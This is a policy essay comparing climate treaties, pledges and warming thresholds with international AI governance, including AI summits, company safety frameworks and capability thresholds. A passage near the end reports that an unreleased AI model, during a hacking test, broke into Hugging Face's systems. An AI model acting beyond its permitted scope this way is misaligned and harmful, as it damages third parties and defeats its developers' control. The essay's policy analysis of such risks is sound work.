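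Non-party trade measures pass the six-question test on what they did and whether they contributed to the result, although they also needed money and willing companies. AI has few suppliers, as such measures require, but it lacks substitutes, and nobody else can make the two leading powers join. The lesson is still actionable for people drafting a treaty that Washington and Beijing both want, who can use it to bring in everyone else. They should penalise countries for being outside the treaty rather than for leaving it, exempt outsiders that meet the standard, and pay poorer countries to comply.

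Drafters of an AI treaty should also choose carefully when it takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 required ratification by 44 named countries and has still not entered into force, because any one of them can block it. The Montreal Protocol's rule, based on a share of world consumption, gave no small country a veto. An AI treaty could take effect once its members held a given share of the world's advanced chips, set high enough that neither the United States nor China would be bound without the other.

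## Voluntary pledges and annual summits: the Paris Agreement and the AI summits

Governments meet at an AI summit every year or so and collect promises from each other and from companies. They have not begun to negotiate a treaty with penalties. Climate negotiators settled on a similar system of voluntary pledges only after trying binding targets, and their reasons for abandoning those targets help show how much we can expect promises to achieve in AI governance.

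### Kyoto's binding targets

The 1992 climate convention gave countries "common but differentiated responsibilities". Rich countries had caused most of the warming, so they were to act first. At the first COP, governments agreed that the next treaty would add no new duties for developing countries. Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries therefore had to cut their combined emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30% of that shortfall.

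The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol because it exempted developing countries from emissions targets. President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, which had already voted against any treaty of this kind, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. China, which was exempt, became the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006, so neither of the two largest emitters had a target when Kyoto's targets began to apply.

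Perlo writes that many countries missed their Kyoto targets, but *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that took part fully had complied, nine of them by using credits for cuts made elsewhere. Most of the countries that met their binding targets could do so without much difficulty. In eastern Europe, factories had closed after communism collapsed, so emissions had fallen well before anyone negotiated a target. Canada was on course to miss its target and withdrew before the 30% surcharge could apply.

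### Copenhagen and the move to pledges

Negotiators hoped to agree on a successor to Kyoto at Copenhagen in December 2009, and more than a hundred heads of state and government attended. On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa worked out a short accord among themselves. Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan and a few others objected to it in the closing session, so the conference "took note" of the text instead of adopting it.

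The Copenhagen accord invited countries to set their own targets, and within months dozens had done so, including the United States, China and India, none of which had accepted a binding target under Kyoto. Six years later, the Paris Agreement made this practice permanent. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, call this trading depth for breadth, meaning that countries accepted weaker obligations in return for wider participation, above all by the United States.

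Under the Paris Agreement, each country submits a pledge every five years that should be stronger than its last. Every two years it reports on its emissions and progress, and experts review the report. Every five years governments assess their collective progress in the global stocktake, which should inform the next pledges. A country has a legal duty to submit a pledge but not to achieve it. A committee can ask a government why it is late but cannot punish it.

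In theory, repeated rounds of pledges raise ambition. Clean technology gets cheaper as people use more of it, so a target that looked expensive in one round may look affordable in the next. Ministers may also dislike appearing to lag behind their neighbours, and campaigners can hold a government to a target it chose. But Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* points out that governments may be reluctant to criticise another country's missed pledge if that would draw attention to their own.

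Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested pledge review in a 2016 experiment in which volunteers played a climate game for money. Groups with a review process set higher targets and made larger pledges, but the review had little effect on what they contributed. A game can't reproduce a decade of domestic politics, but the result is a reason to look at emissions and warming as well as pledges.

### What has happened since Paris

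The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares pledges with emissions every year in its Emissions Gap Report. In the October 2026 edition, it projected 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies and 2.6°C if countries meet their latest pledges in full, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Tandon and Keating (2025) report in *UNEP* that policies in place when governments adopted the Paris Agreement pointed to warming of "just below 4C". The outlook has therefore improved substantially, by more than a degree.

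Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions have not fallen, but their average growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since. According to UNEP's own summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), 63 countries cut their emissions over the past decade, by 1.8 billion tonnes in total, and 124 increased theirs, by 7.2 billion. Current pledges would cut world emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. The most ambitious path UNEP still thinks possible, in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, would require a 45% cut.

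The latest round of pledges fits the theory of rising ambition worst. About 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting 2035 targets. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) finds that the completed round left its warming projection under 2030 and 2035 targets unchanged at 2.6°C, and that collective progress has essentially stalled for five years. The first global stocktake, which ended in Dubai in 2023, called on countries to transition away from fossil fuels, but by September 2025 only a third of the new plans expressed support for doing so.

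#### Pledges or cheaper technology?

UNEP calls the Paris Agreement "pivotal" in lowering the projections and in spreading renewable energy and the policies that support it. It also finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. On this reading, pledges gave ministries a target to plan for and investors a reason to expect more demand for clean power, even where governments missed their targets.

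On the other reading, solar panels, wind turbines and batteries deserve most of the credit. Since 2015, solar and wind have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Governments did not promise growth that fast, so their pledges can't be the whole explanation. Tandon and Keating also report that Turkey and Russia are likely to cut emissions faster than they pledged, while Britain and Canada are likely to fall short. If a country will beat its pledge without trying, the pledge is probably not what is holding its emissions down.

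Some of the improvement may also come from better models. Changes in method accounted for about 0.1°C of the 0.3°C by which UNEP lowered its projections in 2025. We cannot know how the decade would have gone without the Paris Agreement, but the timing suggests that technology did more than the agreement to improve the outlook. The 2035 pledges hardly changed it, while clean electricity met all the growth in world demand for power in 2025, according to Climate Action Tracker.

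Whether progress on emissions came mainly from pledges or from the falling cost of solar power matters for AI, because AI summits can copy only the pledges. If falling costs explain most of the progress, AI pledges lack what made climate pledges easier to keep.

### Why COP31 ended without an agreement

The latest climate summit, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026 without an overarching agreement (Das, *COP31 ends with no major deal*, 2026). Turkey and Australia, which jointly led the talks, had proposed an "Antalya pact" that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The EU, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected it in the final hours (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). By then the summit had run nearly 48 hours past its scheduled close, making it the longest COP ever (The New Indian Express, *Climate deal collapses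 in chaotic end to COP31*, 2026).

COPs are prone to such endings because their members have never agreed on how to vote. Oil-exporting countries opposed the draft rule on majority voting in 1995, and COPs have decided by consensus since. In practice, the president adopts a text if no country formally objects. Presidents have occasionally ignored a lone objector, as Mexico's Patricia Espinosa did with Bolivia in 2010, but they can hardly ignore the whole EU.

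Suppose each possible text is scored from 0, which leaves out fossil fuels, to 10, which sets a date for ending their use. The reluctant countries will accept nothing above 6, and the ambitious countries nothing below 4. A text that scores 4, 5 or 6 can pass, and the reluctant countries will probably push it towards 4 because they mind less if the talks end without an agreement. If their limit drops to 3, no text can pass. Consensus therefore tends to produce weak agreements until the ambitious countries decide that a weak agreement is worse than none, as they did in Antalya.

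The failure was only partial. Delegates adopted many narrower decisions in the closing session, including on support for countries struck by climate disasters. Around 80 countries also signed up to a goal of meeting 35% of the world's final energy demand with electricity by 2035, which they could do without the consent of others. Global Issues' *COP31 enters decisive week as climate talks face political test* (2026) reports that, at the summit's midpoint, some countries doubted there should be an overarching decision at all, and a campaigner warned that such decisions can distract from concrete action.

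### The AI summits

AI summits do not require consensus. The host writes a statement and each government decides whether to sign it, so about 60 countries could endorse the Paris statement even though the United States and Britain refused. This avoids deadlock, but nothing the summits produce is binding.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main statement | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Some companies agreed to government testing of new models |
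| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | Frontier AI Safety Commitments by 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | A foundation for AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | Company promises on usage data and tests in more languages |
| Geneva, 2027 (planned) | | |

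The subject of the AI summits changed as more signatories joined their statements. Britain called its meeting an AI Safety Summit, France held an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU promised to work on thresholds for severe AI risks and aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none. Perlo describes the discussion in Paris as distinctly anti-regulation.

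The broader agenda is partly justified. Most countries have no frontier AI developer and have more reason to care about jobs, languages and access to the technology than about the internal tests of a few foreign companies. But a summit that tries to cover everything may ask very little of the companies that build the most capable models.

### The Seoul commitments and who kept them

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the closest AI equivalent to the pledges under the Paris Agreement. The 16 original signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and China's Zhipu. Four more joined later: Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

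Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris AI summit. The company would assess severe risks before and during training and before release, and define the level of risk it considered intolerable. It would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies also promised to be open about how they were carrying out these commitments. Like countries under the Paris Agreement, they chose the content of their pledges and faced no penalty for failing to meet them, but governments created no equivalent of the Agreement's reporting rules or global stocktake.

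Outsiders did the reviewing instead. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies (60%) had published a framework by the end of 2025, but none of the three Chinese signatories had. The deadline clearly had some effect, since Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the days around the Paris summit. xAI published only a draft, which it said it would revise within three months, but the revision took about six. Even so, the companies did better at producing the promised documents than governments, 95% of which missed their climate deadline in the same month as the summit.

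The quality of the frameworks was much lower. Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practice found in any of the frameworks for each criterion, so many of the weaknesses were not due to a lack of ideas.

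A company can also publish a framework and then ignore it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the usual safety document, and published a short one some weeks later. In an open letter, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them. Nobody could settle the dispute, because the commitments do not say how soon after a release a company must publish its test results.

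An earlier set of promises had a similar record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about promises made to the American government from 2023. The average score was a little over 50%, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. Some may do more than they disclose, but if outsiders cannot check whether a company is keeping its promise, its rivals have little reason to hold back.

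The Seoul commitments also lack the Paris Agreement's expectation that each pledge will be stronger than the last. Anthropic had promised to halt if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its framework in February 2026. This is an example of the free-rider problem. A country that weakened its climate pledge would face no penalty either, but it would be going against a written norm.

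### Binding terms now or pledges first?

Perlo wants negotiators to start drafting binding AI terms before scientists agree on the risks. Perlo's main argument is that AI is developing too fast for negotiators to take 21 annual meetings to reach an agreement, as they did on climate, even if that pace suited a slower problem.

The argument for drafting a treaty in advance is strong. According to Cihon and colleagues, the Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If negotiations on an AI treaty had begun when OpenAI was founded in December 2015, a treaty on that timetable would only now be coming into force. But much of Kyoto's delay was in ratification, which having a draft ready does not shorten. The Paris Agreement took effect less than a year after its adoption, largely because it asked for so little that many governments could approve it quickly.

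Kyoto is also an awkward precedent for Perlo, because its negotiators did what Perlo recommends. They started before the science was settled and wrote binding terms, but the United States never ratified the treaty. Perlo recognises this and blames the negotiators for being too optimistic about what American politicians would ratify. The better lesson is to draft early but with the ratifying legislature in mind. An AI treaty that exempted Chinese companies, for example, would probably meet the same opposition in the Senate as Kyoto's exemption for China did.

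The case for voluntary pledges is that they attract broad participation. Harvard International Review argues that Kyoto's negotiated targets probably discouraged large polluters from taking part, while the freedom to set their own targets brought more than 190 parties into the Paris Agreement. Voluntary promises can also become law. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for the largest developers to adopt safety frameworks much like those promised at the Seoul summit, as a way of complying with the AI Act. Companies had less reason to call this requirement impossible once a dozen of them had met a version of it.

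#### How many parties does an agreement need?

Wide participation matters less in AI governance than in climate policy, where it can make up for weak commitments. Suppose a strict climate treaty covers countries with 25% of world emissions and makes them cut by 20%, while a loose one covers countries with 95% and gets them to cut by 6% (the numbers are invented). The strict treaty reduces world emissions by 0.25 × 20% = 5%, and the loose one by 0.95 × 6% = 5.7%.

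If two countries hosted the companies responsible for 90% of the risk from frontier AI, a strict agreement between them that reduced their share by 20% would lower the total by 18%. That is three times as much as a loose agreement among all countries that lowered the total by 6%. The 88 endorsements in New Delhi are therefore little evidence of how much safer anyone is. Cihon and colleagues mention a critical-mass approach for military AI, in which the powerful states agree on a few separate topics instead of one comprehensive treaty. This approach also suits frontier AI well, because it has few developers.

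The two countries that matter most for AI governance, the United States and China, see each other as military rivals. A country that cuts its emissions may lose some industry, but it does not usually fear that a rival that keeps burning coal will defeat it in a war. Perlo notes that the long dispute over China's status as a developing country never involved security fears of the kind now driving the AI race. A bargain is easier to arrange when there are few parties, but military rivals need more proof that the other side is keeping it.

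### Did climate campaigners misjudge China?

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate professional, warns people working on AI against treating China as a permanent adversary. Many climate campaigners once saw China as a wrecker, with some reason, since it refused binding targets for years and contributed to the failure at Copenhagen. According to the essay, China now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. The essay describes China's participation in international AI forums and the greater attention to safety in its AI governance framework as early signs of a similar turn.

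Campaigners seem to have been right about China's diplomacy but wrong about its industry. China has still not accepted the kind of internationally negotiated, binding target it refused in 2009, and it remains the largest emitter. But clean technology became very profitable to sell and reduced China's dependence on imported fuel. According to the essay itself, China's net-zero plans are rated highly insufficient, and nobody should trust China without verification.

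The lesson for AI is then to ask what China would gain from restraint, and the answer is less encouraging than for solar power. A cheap Chinese solar panel reduces emissions wherever someone installs it, whereas a cheap and capable Chinese model may add to the risk. The essay counts China's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, as a constructive sign. That may be right about access to the technology, but developers cannot withdraw such a model if it proves dangerous.

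China has endorsed the main statements at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but it did not join the ministers' statement on severe risks at Seoul. Harvard International Review reports the view that China avoids Western-led agreements such as the Council of Europe's convention because it wants to write its own rules. A summit host should therefore invite China to help draft a text, which is more likely to succeed than asking it to sign a finished one. This is worth trying even if China's motives are entirely selfish, as they largely were with solar panels.

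### What the next summit's host could change

The Paris model does only moderately well on the six-question test. It brought almost every country into one system, but it is unclear how much the pledges lowered emissions. It also relied on falling costs and had decades to improve, and AI governance can count on neither. Other fields have used peer review for longer, and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, has used it with more force. It reviews countries' laws and publishes a list of countries with serious failings, which banks then treat as riskier. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Julia Morse (2019) found that listed countries adopted the recommended laws sooner than others.

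AI summits have copied the pledge from the Paris Agreement but left out the review. The Swiss government, which will host the Geneva summit, can still apply this lesson from climate policy. Before it asks for new promises, it should commission an independent review of the old ones and publish the results for each company. There are only 20 signatories, so the review would take a small team a few months.

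New company commitments should have a date, a common format and a named reviewer, so that disputes like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro can be settled. They should also include a promise to explain publicly any weakening of a framework before it takes effect. Stelling and colleagues' results suggest that an easy first request would be for every company to adopt the best practices its competitors already follow.

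Switzerland should keep letting governments choose whether to sign, and should not delay a useful statement to win over the last few. If the summits ever become a permanent body, its members should adopt a voting rule at the first meeting, before they know whom it will favour on particular questions. Climate negotiators failed to adopt one at their first meeting in 1995 and have not had another chance to do so.

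Binding terms need to be negotiated in a smaller group than the full summit. Switzerland could invite the United States, China and the few other governments with frontier developers or essential chip suppliers to draft a short agreement alongside the summit, and to specify what evidence of danger would lead them to adopt it. The drafters should consult American senators before they settle the terms. Kyoto's negotiators completed the protocol despite objections the Senate had stated five months earlier.

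## Danger thresholds: warming limits and AI capability limits

An AI agreement that takes effect on evidence of danger needs a way to tell when the danger has arrived. Climate negotiators have used a danger threshold since 2009, when they agreed that warming should stay below 2°C. Schwab wants lawmakers to set thresholds for AI too, by making benchmarks of dangerous capabilities legally binding.

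### Where 2°C and 1.5°C came from

The 1992 climate convention committed countries to preventing "dangerous" interference with the climate, but did not specify how much warming is dangerous. The 2°C figure goes back to William Nordhaus, who pointed out in the 1970s that two or three degrees of warming would take the climate outside its range of the past several hundred thousand years. This comparison did not establish at what temperature harm would begin. European environment ministers adopted 2°C as a limit in 1996. Climate negotiators first agreed on a value in the Copenhagen accord, where they called 2°C "the scientific view" (Barrett and Dannenberg 2013).

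According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), scientists agree that dangerous thresholds exist, but not on where they are. The 1.5°C limit came from small island states, which feared that 2°C of warming would leave them under water. Negotiators took up the idea in Cancún in 2010, and the Paris Agreement included both limits.

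A tipping point is a physical threshold beyond which a change feeds itself. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air, which melts it faster. In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence on such tipping points in the journal *Science*. These are four of their estimates, with warming measured from pre-industrial times:

| System | Best estimate of tipping point | Plausible range | Time the change would take |
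|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical coral reefs | 1.5°C | 1–2°C | About 10 years |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C | 0.8–3°C | About 10,000 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C | 2–6°C | About 100 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C | 1.4–8°C | About 50 years |

The climate therefore has many tipping points, most of them poorly located, and no single temperature at which everything changes.

### A limit mistaken for a cliff

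Many people nevertheless came to think of 1.5°C as a cliff edge. *Notes from the other existential risk* blames the climate movement for this, and says campaigners were unprepared when 2024 passed 1.5°C sooner than anyone expected. They had to explain that they had not lost, and switched to saying that every fraction of a degree matters. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* makes the related complaint that the movement began to deny uncertainty about the climate, even though that uncertainty was already reason enough to cut emissions.

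The essay that criticises the cliff also grants that the temperature limits focused attention and gave campaigners a standard to hold governments to. Britain's net-zero law and the Dutch climate ruling support this, since both drew on the limits. In 2025 the International Court of Justice also treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal countries had agreed on.

The 1.5°C limit could be useful without marking a point where danger suddenly jumps. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour works because the police can measure speed, even though a driver does not suddenly become dangerous at 51. Climate campaigners made the mistake of presenting the 1.5°C rule as a physical threshold. People who campaign for limits on AI could avoid this mistake by saying in advance that the world will probably look much the same the day after a model crosses one.

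### Games with a known and an unknown danger point

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how people cooperate when they do not know the threshold for danger. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany to play in groups of ten, without mentioning climate. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each, like easy emissions cuts, and the next ten cost €1 each, like removing carbon dioxide from the air. Each student had €11 for buying chips and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15.

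The students first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, though neither was binding. In 20 groups, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips to avoid catastrophe. Half of these groups did not know how bad the catastrophe would be, because a spinning wheel would set the loss between €10 and €20. This uncertainty made no significant difference, and 18 of the 20 groups avoided catastrophe. In each of the other two, a single student contributed far less than pledged.

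In the remaining 20 groups, the wheel set a danger point between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had contributed. None of these groups avoided catastrophe. Sixteen had contributed so little that they had no chance of avoiding it, and the other four had at most a 20% chance. They contributed fewer than 80 chips on average, compared with more than 150 in the groups that knew the danger point, even though they had proposed higher targets.

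The students had good selfish reasons to behave this way. Suppose you know that the group needs 150 chips and the nine others contribute 15 each. Your own 15 chips cost €6, and without them you lose €15, so you gain by buying them. If the danger point could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to you, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays, but the chip costs €1. It is worth €2 to the ten of you, so the group would gain if everyone bought more chips, but each member does better by leaving it to the others.

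When the danger point is known, fear of crossing it turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade penalties did, but uncertainty about where that point lies restores the prisoner's dilemma.

#### How narrow the uncertainty had to be

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. If the danger point lies in a range *w* chips wide, each additional chip a player buys lowers the risk by 1/*w* and is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to that player. A chip is therefore worth its €1 price only if *w* is at most 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8. Groups should be able to cooperate if the range is 145–155 (10 chips wide), but not if it is 140–160 (20 chips wide). Ten groups of ten students played each version.

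| Danger point | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30% chance of escape. The results for 150 and for 100–200 exactly match the 2012 results, so the study seems to have reused the 2012 groups.

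The dividing line of 15.8 depends on the stakes. If each student stood to lose €150 instead of €15, it would rise to about 158 chips, and in theory even the range from 100 to 200 would be narrow enough for cooperation. People who are convinced that AI could kill everyone might therefore cooperate without knowing exactly when it becomes dangerous. But a higher cost of restraint lowers the line, and an AI company that holds back may give up large profits.

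Hurlstone and colleagues made the game more like real negotiations by letting groups of six play for ten rounds. Each player started with $40, and if a group contributed too little, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Groups that knew they needed $120 had a 90% chance on average of avoiding catastrophe. Groups that knew only that the required amount was between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance, so uncertainty made catastrophe more likely but not inevitable.

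Some groups in this study received a warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 did not help, and the chance of escape was 38%. A warning that narrowed it to $108–132 raised the chance to 61%, although with only ten groups per version this could have been luck. Members of the groups given the narrower range could have made themselves safe by contributing $22 each, $2 more than an equal share of $120, but only a fifth of these groups reached the required $132.

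### Can students stand in for states and companies?

Most of what researchers know about such games comes from studies of students. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, reviewed 165 studies and found that 92 used only students, while 21 used groups such as policymakers or people in places affected by climate change. They think games with a danger point fit treaty negotiations well. However, players in most games contribute by giving money, whereas climate policy often requires people to stop doing something they profit from. The review cites tentative evidence that groups find it harder to reach a target when players can also take from the common pot. This matters for AI, where contributing would mostly mean not building or releasing something.

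Negotiators may also respond less to scientific evidence than students do. In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, researchers showed climate projections to people attending the 2015 Paris summit and asked what warming they now expected. The negotiators gave the projections less weight than their own earlier beliefs, and adjusted their estimates towards the projections less than business students did. A better estimate of a danger point might therefore change real negotiations less than it changed these games.

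Governments have some advantages over the students, since they meet for decades and can reward and punish each other. But an AI company that pauses may fall behind a rival, a risk that a student who spends €6 on chips does not face. I trust the experiments on the direction of the effect, which simple arithmetic also predicts, but not on how often states or companies would fail.

### Weitzman's argument about unlikely catastrophes

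Uncertainty about a danger can strengthen the reason for everyone to act together, even though it weakens each party's own reason to act. Martin Weitzman made the best-known version of this argument in 2009.

Two forecasts of how much the planet will warm if carbon dioxide doubles could both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C, but differ on the chance of 10°C or more. If a forecast follows a bell curve, that chance is below one in a million. If it follows a curve with a "fat tail", on which extreme values become rare only slowly, the chance is about 1.4%. Scientists have little data on such extremes, so they may be unable to tell which curve is right. But 10°C would be a catastrophe beyond anything in human history, and a 1.4% chance of it would justify great expense to prevent it.

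Weitzman showed that people who estimate a risk from limited data must assign more probability to extreme outcomes, because they may have misjudged how variable the world is. If harm grows faster than probability shrinks as outcomes get worse, the worst outcomes dominate the calculation. In Weitzman's model, the amount worth paying to avoid them has no upper limit, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

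Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's theorem depends on an extreme assumption about value. The assumption implies that people would give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, but nobody behaves that way. Weitzman's argument also applies to asteroids, engineered viruses and many other disasters, and no society can spend without limit on all of them. Weitzman's list of comparable disasters included "runaway computer systems".

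I think Nordhaus is right to reject the conclusion that society should pay an unlimited amount to avoid catastrophe, but a weaker version of the argument holds. If nobody can tell whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or one in a million, a government that treats it as zero is taking a serious risk.

### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

AI rules use two main kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power above which a rule applies to a model. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop.

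The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A common estimate of a model's training compute is six times its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the EU's threshold.

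A developer can work out training compute before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the company's chips and electricity bills, but it is a poor guide to danger. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year (the figure is invented). If an ability first took 10²⁶ operations, the compute needed would fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and drop below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ during the third. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but often necessary in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and advise policymakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number.

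Capability thresholds are closer to the danger itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, includes one for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses another threshold, for automated research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

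OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI must secure a High model before deploying it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

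#### OpenAI's first Critical model

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level. It paused any work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, but now considered the safeguards good enough to release it.

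The threshold worked in one important respect, because OpenAI acted while the evidence was still uncertain. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were sufficient.

Another unreleased OpenAI model caused more trouble that summer than Astra did. During a test of its hacking ability, it broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not classed that model as Critical, so serious harm came from a model on the supposedly safer side of the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after the break-in and the first evidence about Astra, and says the company needs to go beyond its current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting that framework.

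### How developers decide that a model has crossed a threshold

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into successful attacks. OpenAI based its conclusion on all of this evidence rather than on any single score.

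Scores also go out of date quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that one OpenAI model scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and another scored 76% in November. If a legislature had set a limit of 50% that August, a model would have exceeded it by November, sooner than most parliaments could bring a bill to a second reading. Once a model scores 100%, the test cannot distinguish it from an even more capable one.

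Biological risks are harder to test than hacking because testers cannot ask a model's users to release a pathogen. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them does not prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. The company admitted that its preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

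Anthropic has changed its thresholds repeatedly. According to its revision log (Anthropic, 2026), it split its threshold for automated research in two in March 2025 and rewrote one for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a research threshold, but said this required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The log also records lapses in 2024, when Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and ran others without some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities.

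The missing techniques might matter, though the three days hardly do. A test shows only what a model did with particular instructions and tools, so a better tester may find capabilities that the test missed.

In the current version of its policy, which no longer includes the promise to halt, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better to be honest about this than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. That is reasonable for a voluntary policy, but the difficulty of specifying tests suggests that a law with fixed benchmarks would quickly go wrong.

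### Red lines for AI

Some campaigners want international limits on AI that no developer or government may cross. In *Drawing Red Lines w/ Su Cizem*, Haimes discusses these "red lines" with a policy analyst who works to build agreement on them. The Global Call for AI Red Lines was launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories. It asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. That deadline is weeks away, and governments have not begun to negotiate a treaty to set them.

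The proposed red lines cover both uses of AI, such as giving it control of nuclear weapons, and capabilities, such as copying itself without permission. Limits on use are easier to agree on because nobody has to measure a model's ability first. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Verifying compliance would still be difficult, but both sides know what the statement means. A ban on models above some level of ability would have the same problem that Barrett and Dannenberg's students faced, because nobody knows where the danger begins and each developer gains by going a little further.

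### Should capability benchmarks become law?

Barrett and Dannenberg advise against continuing to rely on fear of the danger and recommend creating penalties that people can be sure of. This advice is the best argument for Schwab's proposal. Even a somewhat arbitrary legal limit can be useful, because a company can know when it will be fined without knowing when its model becomes catastrophic. But everyone must be able to tell when a model has crossed the limit.

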